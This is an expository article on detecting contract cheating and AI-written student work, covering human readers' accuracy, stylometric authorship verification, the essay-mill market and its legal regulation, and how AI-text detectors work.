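Most people do badly at spotting AI text even when asked to. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants' ratings of news texts did not differ significantly between those written by people and those written by six language models. Participants did no better with the output of small models that anyone can download. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 on text, images and voices. In the studies that used personal statements, essays or academic manuscripts, readers were right 58% of the time on average.

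Ramos's review is probably too pessimistic about the best readers, because it treats the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each one judged. It therefore does not count Goodman and colleagues' two admissions raters as better than chance, although they were 97% and 99% accurate on personal statements. The review also includes a small study by Kober and colleagues that directly tested the effect of a warning. In that study, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. They were 85% accurate when they knew that a chatbot was possible and 52% accurate when they did not.

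The admissions officers in the Isley study were somewhere in between. Given one AI-written and one human essay, they would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. About half the essays were AI-written, and the detector classed 68% of those the officers leaned towards calling AI as AI-written. Such a lean roughly doubles the odds that a text is AI-written, whereas a flag from an untrained Deakin marker multiplied the odds of bought work by 3.4.

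The Deakin markers were largely looking for poor work, which is probably one reason readers do worse with AI. Ghostwriters who had not taken the course missed the point of the question or used the wrong theory, and markers who knew the course could see this. The AI answers at Reading mostly earned better marks than the students' answers. A marker who looks for a misread question or a missing section will pass a competent AI essay and may flag a struggling student's own work.

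### Readers who use chatbots every day

Language models' writing has its own patterns, however, and people who read a lot of it can learn them. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave readers 300 non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by language models from the same headlines. Four readers who never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about half of the human ones, and were confident in their answers. A fifth reader, who edited AI text daily, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well.

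They tested these five on articles from three models, including some that a model had paraphrased and some written to avoid the signs the readers had described. By majority vote, the five missed one of the 150 AI articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones. They had no training or feedback. They most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", followed by predictable sentence patterns. One noticed that the models kept giving people the same names, and Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o, one of the three models. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people's grammar to be more correct than machines', when it is actually less correct.

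Even this panel's accusations could often be wrong where AI text is rare. Finding no false positives in 150 articles is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%. If 3% of texts were AI-written, a panel with that rate would be right in only about 60% of its accusations. The articles were also professionally edited journalism, which may differ from AI text more clearly than student essays do. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 an article, which is affordable for a disputed dissertation but not for every piece of coursework.

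The task is still possible with more recent models. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that one reader, judging 120 introductions to research papers without knowing how many were AI-written, got 108 right, mistaking six AI introductions for human and six human ones for AI. Anthropic's Claude wrote the AI introductions. The reader identified all 30 that followed a standard scheme for structuring introductions, but only 24 of the 30 written from a basic prompt. The result comes from a single reader who knew the field, but it fits Russell and colleagues' finding that some people can do this very well.

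The next table compares three kinds of reader, assuming that 22% of texts are AI-written, the highest base rate considered for student cheating. At that rate, clearing every text without a test would be right 78% of the time. The lecturers are 63 university teachers whom Fiedler and Döpke tested on excerpts resembling German theses, in a study that Ramos includes. The three groups read different kinds of text, so small differences between the rows mean little.

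| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers | 57% | 64% | 31% | 84% |
| One frequent chatbot user (average of five) | 86.9% | 94.4% | 81% | 96% |
| Reader of research introductions | 90% | 90% | 72% | 97% |

Practice seems to help, as it did at Deakin, if readers find out when they are wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and were asked which was AI-written. Those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better at judging when to trust themselves. But picking one of a pair is easier than judging a single essay. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy to only about 55% on text from GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT.

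Writers can adapt as well. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges who compared paired documents from the two groups picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, so the warning helped slightly.

A change of model can reduce a reader's accuracy far more. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. The fourth round used articles from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model whose contractions and slang this reader took as signs of a human writer. The reader caught 17% of them, and none in the fifth round, when the o1-pro articles were also meant to avoid detection. By then the reader was judging almost every article to be human, so that verdict was no evidence that a person had written it.

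## Comparing a text with its supposed author's earlier writing

The markers in the blind trials were reading strangers' work. A university usually has more evidence because it has marked the same student before, and authorship verification compares the new text with that earlier work. The method requires enough of the student's own writing, but it doesn't require a copied source.

### Habits of wording

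There are usually several ways to say the same thing. In *Detecting Contract Cheating via Stylometric Methods*, Juola (2017) gives the example of a fork in a table setting, which one person describes as "to" the left of the plate and another as "on" or "at" the left. Writers choose among such near-synonyms largely out of habit, and a computer can count how often they use each one.

The classic case is the Federalist Papers, a set of political essays from the 1780s. Either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written some of them. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted words in essays that each man had certainly written. As Juola recounts, Madison never used "while", Hamilton never used "whilst", and the disputed essays had "whilst" throughout. Hamilton never used "by" more than 13 times per thousand words, whereas Madison used it at least five times and often as many as 19.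 An essay with 14 uses per thousand words points to Madison, but one with ten could be by either man.

Few words distinguish two writers as clearly as "whilst", so most methods combine many weaker habits. José Binongo did this for *The Royal Book of Oz*, which might have been by L. Frank Baum or by Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series after Baum's death. Binongo counted how often each passage used the 50 most common words in the Oz books. Very common words are suitable because writers need them whatever the subject. He treated the 50 frequencies as coordinates, which placed similar passages close together, and the disputed book fell among Thompson's. Thompson used "up", "down" and similar words about twice as often as Baum, who preferred "which" and "but".

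The simplest way to compare two texts is to calculate the ordinary distance between their points:

Distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the rates of the first word in the two texts, a₂ and b₂ those of the second, and so on. Suppose that between a student's earlier essays and a new one, the rate per thousand words goes from six to two for "but", from four to nine for "which" and from nine to ten for "by". The distance is √(16 + 25 + 1), or about 6.5. Real programs use many more words, or short strings of characters, which also capture word endings and punctuation.

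Nobody writes two essays with identical word frequencies, so the program also needs a threshold. Researchers set it by measuring the distance between texts in many pairs by the same author and many pairs by different authors. The two sets of distances overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Coursework is also harder to attribute than the Federalist Papers, because Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and plenty of writing by both, whereas a student's ghostwriter could be anyone.

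### Looking for the odd one out

Juola, who runs a firm that analyses authorship, proposes using the rest of the class for comparison. After a few assignments, a lecturer has several papers of much the same kind by each student. If one student's latest paper is closer to a classmate's earlier work than to the student's own, somebody should look into it, although this does not show that the classmate wrote it. Over a whole degree, a bought essay should stand out from the rest of the student's record. If two papers submitted under one name have different authors, the student did not write at least one of them, and the university can establish this without finding the ghostwriter.

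As Juola acknowledges, a student's first paper has nothing to be compared with, and a student who always used the same ghostwriter would have a consistent record. Juola thought the second problem was minor because few essay mills could promise the same writer for years. But in Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019), Lancaster reports seeing a provider tell students to keep hiring the same writer so that style-tracking tools would not catch them. A consistent record is evidence that one person wrote everything in it, but to conclude that this person is the student, the university needs at least one text that the student certainly wrote.

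### Tests on free and commercial software

In *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry*, Ison (2020) asked whether a lecturer with no programming skills could make this comparison with free software. Ison took passages of about 500 words from ten articles in an aviation journal, five by one known author and five by other people. Average accuracy ranged from 33% for Signature, the simplest of the three programs tested, to 88.9% for the best version of JStylo. The third program, JGAAP, averaged 74.4% with one statistical method and 43.7% with another.

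Published researchers have more settled styles than students, so even the best result may not carry over to students. Most of the test passages also seem to have come from the other authors, in which case a program that always answered "someone else" would have scored well. When JGAAP had to distinguish a passage by the known author from one by another person, it scored at most 25% before Ison changed the settings and 87.5% afterwards. Ison knew the right answers and could see which settings worked. A lecturer checking a suspicious essay would not know the answer, and might keep changing the settings until the program confirmed the suspicion.

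The Deakin researchers tested a commercial tool, Turnitin's Authorship Investigate, on essays they had bought. The tool compares features such as sentence length and complexity with a student's earlier work and flags a submission for the marker if it falls outside the expected range. Times Higher Education reports that the software had seven earlier assignments by each student for comparison. Twenty-four markers each judged 20 assignments, six of them bought, then received the software's reports and could revise their judgments. The markers detected 48% of the bought assignments before seeing the reports and 59% afterwards, with no significant change in false positives.

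This gain is smaller than the 24 percentage points that followed Deakin's three-hour workshop, though software is easier to provide to every marker. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Turnitin paid the direct costs of the trial and employed one of the researchers, but had agreed in advance that the researchers would publish whatever they found. They tested an early version of the software, and later versions may be better. Still, if markers miss 41% of bought essays, their clearance is weak evidence that a student wrote the work. Even if they never accused an honest student, clearing an essay would only reduce the odds that it was bought to about two-fifths of what they had been.

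### A ghostwriter detector for Danish high schools

The largest test, reported in *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues, 2019), used 131,095 essays by 10,095 pupils. The essays came from a company whose software covers 90% of Danish high schools. Each pupil had written 13 essays on average, and the average length was nearly 6,000 characters.

They trained a neural network to judge how similar two essays are in style. It reads characters rather than words, and runs 700 filters over every stretch of eight characters and 500 over every stretch of four. It keeps only each filter's strongest response, which reduces an essay of any length to 1,200 numbers. Both essays go through the same filters, a design called a Siamese network. The network then passes the differences between the two sets of numbers through four more layers to produce a similarity score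 between 0 and 1.

To check a new essay, the system compares it with each of the pupil's earlier ones and combines the scores:

Combined score = sum of (e^(−0.1 × age in months) × similarity), over all earlier essays

The first factor gives a recent essay about 3.3 times the weight of one written a year earlier. If the combined score falls below a threshold, the system flags the new essay.

Stavngaard and colleagues tested the system on 3,688 pupils whose work had not been used to develop it. For each pupil, they gave it the pupil's most recent essay and, separately, an essay by another pupil chosen at random. It detected 89.6% of the substituted essays and classified 87.5% of all cases correctly. Burrows's Delta, an older method based on the 150 most common words, classified 67.7% correctly.

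Much of this accuracy depends on having a long record. *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School* (Lorenzen, Hjuler and Alstrup, 2019) used the same design and data to compare only two essays at a time, and its network was right about 72% of the time. Checking a first-year student with one earlier essay on file would be closer to this two-essay comparison.

The published "false accusation rate" of 14.1% is the share of accusations that were wrong when half the essays were someone else's. The false positive rate, the share of honest essays flagged, works out at 14.7%. A stricter setting lowers this to 9.8% but catches only 82.5% of substituted essays. The next table shows what happens when fewer essays are someone else's, using the same base rates as for the Deakin markers.

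| Share of essays by someone else | Setting | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Usual | 86% | 89% |
| 50% | Strict | 89% | 84% |
| 7.9% | Usual | 34% | 99.0% |
| 7.9% | Strict | 42% | 98.4% |
| 0.5% | Usual | 3% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | Strict | 4% | 99.9% |

At the usual setting, a flag multiplies the odds that someone else wrote the essay by about six, much like a flag from a trained Deakin marker. A clearance cuts the odds to about an eighth of what they were, compared with about a fifth for a trained marker. That is a good result for software without subject knowledge, but the test used other pupils' essays in place of ghostwritten ones. A professional ghostwriter's work might be easier to distinguish from a teenager's, or harder if the ghostwriter is practised at imitating teenagers.

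Stavngaard and colleagues had no essays known to be ghostwritten, so they assumed that all the pupils had written their own. Some surely had not, which means that some of the "false" accusations were probably correct. The same problem prevents a realistic test. If 3% of the supposedly honest essays are ghostwritten and the researchers add about as many substituted essays, a perfect detector would flag both kinds, and about half of its accusations would appear false. The researchers recommend using the system only to warn the teacher, who should make the decision.

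### One student's twenty assignments

In September 2018, police told the University of Northampton that a student had been paying a well-known essay mill. Tutors had independently reported the student's master's dissertation as suspiciously good. The university investigated and found extensive contract cheating over two years. In *Stylometric Comparison of Professionally Ghost-Written and Student-Written Assignments*, Crockett and Best then analysed the style of all 20 assignments from those years. They already knew that eight were ghostwritten, because seven of the files contained a ghostwriter's name or a provider's details and tutors had identified the dissertation.

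Crockett and Best counted the most common words and word pairs in each assignment and used software to group assignments with similar frequencies. They repeated this with different numbers of words and kept the groupings that recurred. Sixteen assignments fell into four groups, and four did not fit consistently anywhere. One group contained three assignments from the essay mill the police had named and a fourth of unknown origin. Crockett and Best suggest that the mill had a house style. They judged that seven more assignments were very probably ghostwritten.

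Crockett and Best add that the same groups would have emerged without the names in the files. That is true, but the groups would have been much harder to interpret. Each of the four contained at least one assignment known to be ghostwritten, so none could safely serve as a sample of the student's own style. They also had no honest student's work for comparison, and an honest student's essays and reports might fall into several groups too. One group consisted entirely of two dissertations and their drafts. Crockett and Best took this as a sign that one ghostwriter might have written both dissertations, but dissertations also resemble one another in form.

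Crockett's *Forensic Assignment Stylometry* later analysed the same assignments by how rare each word was, instead of which words they contained. The core groups remained, but some assignments changed groups. Five that investigators had thought were probably the student's own now grouped with a ghostwritten assignment, which they had not done consistently in the earlier analysis.

### Why coursework strains the method

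Researchers developed stylometry mainly on novels and plays by experienced writers. Students are still learning, and their courses are meant to change how they write. Lorenzen and colleagues found that Danish pupils' writing grew steadily less like their first essays over three years, which is why the ghostwriter detector gives old essays less weight. A student's rapid improvement may therefore look like a switch to bought essays.

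Assignments also differ in kind. Crockett imagines a student who submits a technical report and two essays, one of them bought. Some analyses will pair the two essays because they share a genre, while others will pair the report with the essay the student wrote. An investigator with only the three texts cannot tell which analysis to believe. By contrast, when a whole class answers the same question in the same format, the similarity hides individual habits.

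Programs can also mistake a topic for a style. In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025) found that the letters "nur" were among the most important features their verification program used. The letters probably came from words such as "nursing" and from a report on a poem about a nurse. Such a program could mistake a student who changed subject for a different author.

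Most of the Northampton assignments were between 1,000 and 5,000 words long, far shorter than a novel. Researchers also have very few real ghostwritten essays, so both Ison and the Danish team substituted honest work by other people. Several ghostwriters may share one dissertation. Spelling and grammar checkers are also making students' mistakes less useful as evidence by removing them.

Crockett, who has worked on such cases for about a decade, says that different analyses of a student's work "very rarely" all agree, but recommends them as a quick way to decide what to investigate further. In a second Northampton case, six of a student's ten assignments contained traces of essay mills or ghostwriters. The analysis grouped these six with two others and set apart two early pieces that the student may have written. That gives tutors two more assignments to reread and two possible samples of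 the student's own style. Crockett also reports that fewer files now contain useful hidden data, so investigators will have to rely more on style.

Verification is more useful when other evidence has already raised suspicion. If that evidence puts the chance that an essay was bought at 30%, a flag as strong as the Danish system's would raise it to about 72%. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. A payment record and a change in style are close to independent, but a lecturer's feeling that an essay "doesn't sound like her" and a program's measurement of the same change are largely one piece of evidence. Counting both would overstate the case against the student.

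### When the other writer is a chatbot

A chatbot has its own patterns of wording, so verification should reject its essays about as often as it rejects another person's. Oliveira and colleagues tested this at the University of Melbourne, using GPT-4's answers to questions that students had also answered. Their program rejected 60.7% of GPT-4's short survey answers and 78.9% of its software-engineering assignments, broadly similar to the rates for other students' work, about 62% and 69%. Its overall scores imply that it also rejected roughly a fifth of the students' own writing. The samples were small, with only 20 students in the software-engineering set, and no text mixed a student's sentences with GPT-4's.

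Asking a model to imitate a particular person has mostly not been enough to pass verification, according to three papers: *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026), and *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026). However, results vary between models and may not last.

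The reference texts are a bigger problem. In *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026), software learned the styles of 50 bloggers from posts that predate generative AI. It then matched 81.5% of the bloggers' other posts to the right person, but only 15% after a model had rewritten those posts to be clearer and more professional. Conventional grammar correction lowered accuracy by only 15 percentage points. Coursework may differ from blogs, but many students now edit their essays with AI. If a student wrote first-year essays unaided and later uses a rewriting tool that the university allows, verification may well flag the later work. The student's style would have changed, but that would not be evidence of cheating. An AI-text detector might not reveal the cause, since *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that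 AI editing leaves a weaker and different trace from AI generation.

The opposite error matters more for certifying authorship. If a model also rewrote or generated the earlier essays, a new essay it wrote from scratch may match them well. The same problem arises when a student always uses the same ghostwriter. Juola's answer was that essay mills can't promise the same writer for years, but a chatbot is always available. Its style may shift when the company releases a new version, but then honest students who use it for editing would seem to change style at the same time.

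Universities could collect a supervised writing sample from each new student, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest. That would establish who wrote the reference text. But a few hundred words written under a time limit would be a small sample, and unlike a researched essay. The student's style would also keep changing afterward.

The record against ghostwriters therefore suggests that verification will be useful when other evidence already exists, but will not work as a certificate of human authorship. It should work best for people who published a great deal before chatbots existed, such as established novelists or senior academics. A student who started university in 2026 at 18 was about 14 when ChatGPT came out, and may have no unaided adult writing on file.

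## How the essay market responded to detection and to law

When a university adopts a new authorship check, it changes what a cheating student needs to buy. Essay mills and their competitors have had two decades to respond to new checks, and later to laws against their business. Their responses give some idea of how sellers of disguised AI text will behave.

### What students can buy, and for how much

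Rigby, Burton and colleagues (2015), in *Contract cheating & the market in essays*, note that at many essay mills an essay needed within 48 hours typically costs more than one needed in a month. They cite an estimate that the UK market was worth £200 million in 2006 and a report that one company had 3,500 writers, but they call the available information patchy.

Freelancers on general job sites charge much less than the A$166 to A$713 that Lines paid for 2,000 words. Lancaster (2018), in *Profiling the international academic ghost writers who are providing low-cost essays*, searched for "write essay" on Fiverr, a site where people advertise small jobs, and found 96 sellers. They charged an average of US$31.73 per 1,000 words, or about $63 for a 2,000-word essay. Together they had done about $270,000 of essay business, or roughly $2,800 each. Kenya was the most common location they gave. By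 October 2018, the same search found more than twice as many sellers, and the average price had dropped to $5.73 per 1,000 words. Both averages use each seller's cheapest offer, so some students paid more.

Students offered to pay close to the earlier Fiverr price. Times Higher Education's *Contract cheating requests ‘blatant and wide-ranging’* (2019) reports an analysis of 1,579 Twitter messages in which students offered an average of $33.32 per 1,000 words. The most common payment was $20.

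File-sharing sites turn customers into suppliers. WCET's *How Contract Cheating Works* (2016), from an American association for online higher education, describes one company's emails with the subject line "We need a hero!", which ask recipients to upload study materials or become a "tutor", which in practice means writing other people's essays. Homework-help sites sell subscriptions that let students post questions for paid experts to answer. According to BioMed Central's *Cheating during the pandemic*, requests on one popular site rose by almost 200% during the pandemic, and many of them showed the marks each question carried. The site advertised answers within 30 minutes, fast enough for many online exams.

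Australian university students turned to friends and relatives for ghostwritten coursework more than to professionals. Friends and relatives usually charge nothing and don't advertise, and regulators can do little about them.

### Originality as a selling point

In *Students as consumers*, Bateman, Rigby and colleagues, like Lancaster, describe students switching from copying to bespoke essays in response to text-matching software. The sellers' response is easier to see. Besides guaranteeing originality, some Fiverr sellers supplied a Turnitin report with the essay. Others sold access to Turnitin accounts so that students could check their own work before the university did.

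A buyer could not easily tell whether such a guarantee was honest. Rigby and colleagues compare essays to used cars in George Akerlof's economic theory of "lemons", in which buyers cannot recognise quality and bad products drive out good ones. PayPal would not refund essay buyers because it classed essays as intangible goods. Students looked for honest reviews on internet forums, but after monitoring these forums, the researchers concluded that bad companies were deliberately spreading confusion there. Some companies also punished customers who had used stolen credit cards by posting their essays online, where Turnitin would find them. The resulting mistrust probably kept some students out of the market, which helped universities without costing them anything.

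### What would deter a buyer

Rigby and colleagues also tested how price, quality and risk affect the decision to buy. Because real demand is hidden, they gave 90 undergraduates at three UK universities hypothetical choices about a real assignment, due two or three weeks later. Each student saw eight sets of three essays and could choose one from each set or decide to write their own. The essays ranged from a third-class grade to a first and from £25 to £100. The chance of getting caught was either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and the penalty was either a zero for the course unit or repeating the year. Students also predicted their own grade. To measure each student's appetite for risk, the researchers had them choose between gambles and played one out for money.

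Half the students chose a bought essay at least once, and seven did so every time. Students who were more willing to take risks were more likely to buy. Students whose first language was not English were also more likely to buy, with 15 of these 18 doing so at least once, compared with 30 of the other 72. Rigby and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small group.

The statistical model sorts students into two groups and scores each option. The higher an option's score, the more likely a student is to choose it. In the group open to buying, each extra pound in price lowers the score by 0.014. Compared with a third, a lower second adds 1.0, an upper second 1.9 and a first 2.6. Each combination of risk and penalty has its own coefficient, which also covers everything else that comes with buying an essay, such as the time saved and any guilt, so it can be positive.

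| Chance of getting caught | Penalty | Coefficient, reluctant group | Coefficient, group open to buying | Most that an open student expecting a third would pay for a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Zero for the unit | −3.3 | 1.3 | £280 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Repeat the year | −2.9 | 0.1 | £190 |
| 1 in 100 | Zero for the unit | −3.6 | 0.4 | £210 |
| 1 in 100 | Repeat the year | −4.3 | −2.1 | £40 |

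The prices in the last column follow from the coefficients:

Highest price = (score for the bought grade − score for the expected grade + risk-and-penalty coefficient) ÷ 0.014

In the first row this is (2.609 − 0 + 1.284) ÷ 0.014, or about £280. All but the last of these prices are extrapolations, because they are well above £100, the highest essay price in the experiment. The £40 is not reliably different from zero.

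The coefficients for the reluctant students are strongly negative in every row but too imprecise to rank. These students would rarely buy an essay under any of the four conditions, so tougher enforcement could prevent few purchases among them. For the other students, risk and penalty reinforce each other. Raising the risk of being caught tenfold cuts the odds that a student will choose a given essay over their own work by a factor of about 2.4 when the penalty is a zero, and by a factor of nearly nine when the penalty is repeating the year.

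These were stated choices, made on campus in a study run by academics. Some students may not have taken them seriously, and others may have been afraid to incriminate themselves. Unlike real buyers, the students also knew the exact risk and could be sure of the grade. Even the milder penalty was harsher than many universities impose for a first offence.

Still, this is the best available evidence on deterrence, and it suggests that a test can deter students even if it catches few cheats. A 1 in 100 risk of being caught, combined with a severe penalty, largely removed students' willingness to pay for essays. But a severe penalty also does more harm to a student whom the test wrongly flags. And a test that caught only one bought essay in 100 would be useless for certifying authorship, because passing it would hardly change the odds that a student had written the work.

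### Laws against the sellers

In 2014, the Sydney Morning Herald reported that nearly 1,000 students had used MyMaster, a Chinese-language site that sold coursework, and that some had paid up to A$1,000 for an assignment. Universities could discipline the site's customers, but Australia had no specific law at the time against selling coursework to students.

New Zealand had passed such a law in 2011, but it had little effect. Prosecutors had to prove that a seller intended to give a student an unfair advantage, and the maximum fine was NZ$10,000. Draper and Newton's *A legal approach to tackling contract cheating?* identified only one case as of 2017, concerning Assignments4U, a company that had taken more than NZ$1.1 million over five years. The court allowed the authorities to seize property, and they did not take the case any further.

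Draper and Newton thought better-drafted laws could solve much of the problem. Essay mills' terms and conditions typically make the student responsible for any misuse, so a company can offer a choice of grade and still deny that it meant to help anyone cheat. They proposed a strict liability offence, which would not require proof of intent. A seller would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to stop the student submitting the work, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough. They also proposed that the law apply to foreign sellers, as the UK's Bribery Act applies to foreign companies that do some of their business in the UK.

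Amigud and Dawson doubted that banning contract cheating services would achieve much. The services were already illegal in 18 jurisdictions, so the two researchers examined part of the market to see whether contractors still operated in those places. They found contractors openly selling both to and from jurisdictions that had banned the trade.

Draper and Newton agreed that earlier laws had been ineffective and that enforcement across borders would be difficult. They also conceded that nobody could measure a new law's effect, since there was no reliable baseline and a ban might make students less willing to admit to buying essays. Amigud and Dawson's evidence does not settle the matter either, because it shows that sellers survived the bans, but they might have sold more without them. The disagreement is mainly about whether a better law could reach enough sellers.

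Ireland banned providing and advertising cheating services in 2019, Australia passed its own law in 2020, and England banned commercial services in 2022. The Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews standards in UK higher education, had supported legislation in *Essay mills and the case for legislation*. It recommended wording that covered cheating services in general, because essay mills are hard to define and some writers work for students directly. England's law had been in force for only about seven months when ChatGPT appeared, so the law's effect on the essay trade will be almost impossible to separate from ChatGPT's.

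Australia's law leaves the discipline of students to their universities. It prohibits anyone from providing, offering or arranging work that students are required to do themselves, and the regulator, TEQSA, does not have to show that the work went to a particular student. TEQSA can also ask the Federal Court to block websites. AcademicJobs' *Australian Court Fines Chegg $500K for Facilitating University Academic Cheating* reports that TEQSA has disrupted nearly 370 sites and 925 social media accounts. These totals are a better measure of TEQSA's activity than of how much students buy, because one essay mill can run several websites that send orders to the same writers, and it can replace a blocked site cheaply.

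### The case against Chegg

In October 2024 TEQSA took Chegg, an American company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, to court. TEQSA alleged that Chegg had broken the law five times in 2021 and 2022 through Expert Q&A, a subscription service that answered students' questions. Chegg admitted three contraventions, all involving students at Monash University. In March 2026 Justice Lenehan of the Federal Court of Australia ordered Chegg to pay a penalty of A$500,000, out of a maximum of A$1,665,000, and costs of A$150,000 (*Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*, 2026). According to TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*, the case was the first of its kind in Australia.

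One of the three students uploaded an engineering assignment. An expert working for Chegg's Indian subsidiary posted a handwritten solution within about a day, and the student later submitted work with identical errors. Another student uploaded screenshots of an exam and received answers the same day. In the third case, the judge assumed that a different subscriber had posted the programming task and that the student had found the answer on the site. Monash, not Chegg, reported the matter to TEQSA, though Chegg told the university who had uploaded the questions and viewed the answers.

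Chegg's rules prohibited all of this. Subscribers had to accept an honour code, and the company had told its experts not to answer exam questions. Justice Lenehan gave Chegg some credit for these measures when setting the penalty, but they did not excuse the contraventions. TEQSA did not need evidence that Chegg had acted deliberately. The outcome supports Draper and Newton's view that a well-drafted law can apply despite a seller's disclaimers.

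The Chegg case is weaker evidence that the law can control the rest of the market. Chegg was a public company with a known address, substantial revenue and lawyers who agreed the penalty in advance, yet judgment came nearly four years after the last contravention. A freelancer who changes accounts every few months would be much harder to pursue, and the case would hardly be worth the cost.

The ruling may also be hard to apply to AI. Justice Lenehan interpreted "work" in the statute as a person's intellectual labour rather than its product. The judge chose this meaning to avoid narrowing the law, in a case where all of Chegg's experts were human. Another court would have to decide how the definition applies to a company whose chatbot writes a student's essay.

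### The market after ChatGPT

By the time of the judgment, Chegg had already lost most of its customers. The Federal Court of Australia gives its worldwide subscriber numbers as about 8.1 million in 2022 and 2.87 million in 2025, a fall of 65%. Annual revenue fell from about US$729 million to US$330 million. In Australia, subscriber numbers fell by 72%, from about 117,000 to 33,000. The Australian decline was only slightly steeper than the global one, so competition from chatbots is a better explanation than TEQSA's lawsuit. Chegg told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was affecting its growth in new customers.

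Some experts had expected this, suggesting in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (2023) that chatbots might threaten essay mills far more than legislation had. Lancaster predicted that there would be no market for ordinary, quickly written essays and that sellers would have to offer something a machine could not.

Kenya's essay writers seem to have borne out both predictions. The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Pendant des années, plus de 40 000 Kenyans étaient rémunérées* that at least 40,000 people in Nairobi wrote essays for foreign students at the trade's peak, and that the trade has since shrunk to almost nothing. The remaining work is revising AI-generated text to pass as human. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* describes a similar, earlier change in transcription. Work began drying up for Frida Mwangi,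 a Kenyan transcriber, in 2017, and employers later wanted her to correct AI transcripts instead. Software companies also now sell tools that they say make AI text pass as human.

The 40,000 is a rough figure for an informal trade. Essay mills may not have lost customers at the same rate as writers lost work, because a mill could have a chatbot write the essays and still charge for them. Students who stopped buying essays may also have kept cheating by using a chatbot themselves.

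### What sellers will do next, and what a price near zero changes

Sellers have repeatedly adapted to whichever test universities enforce. They responded to text matching by selling original essays, and at least one provider responded to style tracking by advising students to keep the same writer. Now that universities use AI-text detectors, people are selling ways to get past them. If universities or publishers start to require keystroke logs or signed declarations, somebody will probably sell those too. A new check can still be useful if it makes cheating slower or more expensive, but its accuracy before sellers adapt is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

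The main difference from the old market is that a chatbot costs a student almost nothing. Rigby and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a student in the group open to buying expects an upper second and can get a first, with a 1 in 100 chance of being caught:

| Penalty | Chance of choosing the essay at £100 | Chance of choosing it if it is free |
|---|---|---|
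| Zero for the unit | 43% | 75% |
| Repeat the year | 6% | 21% |

The experiment's price range did not extend to zero, and a chatbot does not guarantee a first-class grade. Some students also see using AI as less serious than buying an essay, which would make them more willing to do it than the model implies. Chatbots remove the lemons problem too, because students can read the answer before deciding whether to submit it.

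On these figures, a severe penalty would more than make up for the fall in price, but only if students believe they might get caught. The Guardian's count and Newton's survey suggest that UK universities confirmed cases against between 2% and 6% of the students who cheated with AI in a year. Some students cheat repeatedly, so the risk on any one assignment would be lower, but it may not be far from the 1 in 100 in the experiment. That risk deterred most of the students who were open to buying, but only when the penalty was repeating the year. Students who cheated with AI may have thought the risk was smaller or expected a lighter penalty. A university that wants to impose a heavy penalty needs evidence strong enough to justify it.

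## AI-text detectors in universities

An AI-text detector works from the submitted text alone, so a university can run it on every essay without needing the student's earlier essays or a marker who knows the course. Many universities began doing this in 2023, when Turnitin added a detector to the text-matching software they already had. Because the detector looks only for AI-generated text, essays by human ghostwriters should still pass.

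### Predictability tests and trained classifiers

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model can estimate, for each word in an essay, how likely that word was to come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first word, p₂ to the second and so on, up to n words, then:

Perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

If the model assigns every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Surprising words raise it. Chatbots mostly generate words to which they assign a high probability, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than a person's. Some tests also measure "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies across the text. The detector flags a text that is too predictable or too even.

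The other kind is a classifier. Its makers train a neural network to tell apart texts known to be written by humans or by AI. The network gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The makers can then search for human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrain it on those, which is called hard-negative mining. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers and GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. But Shan and colleagues list GPTZero among the trained classifiers, so it may well combine the two methods.

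It should be easier to train a detector to catch AI text than ghostwritten work, because examples are easier to get. The Deakin researchers had to buy 48 assignments to test 15 markers, whereas a detector company can cheaply generate as many examples as it needs from the few language models that most people use.

### The traces of generation and of editing

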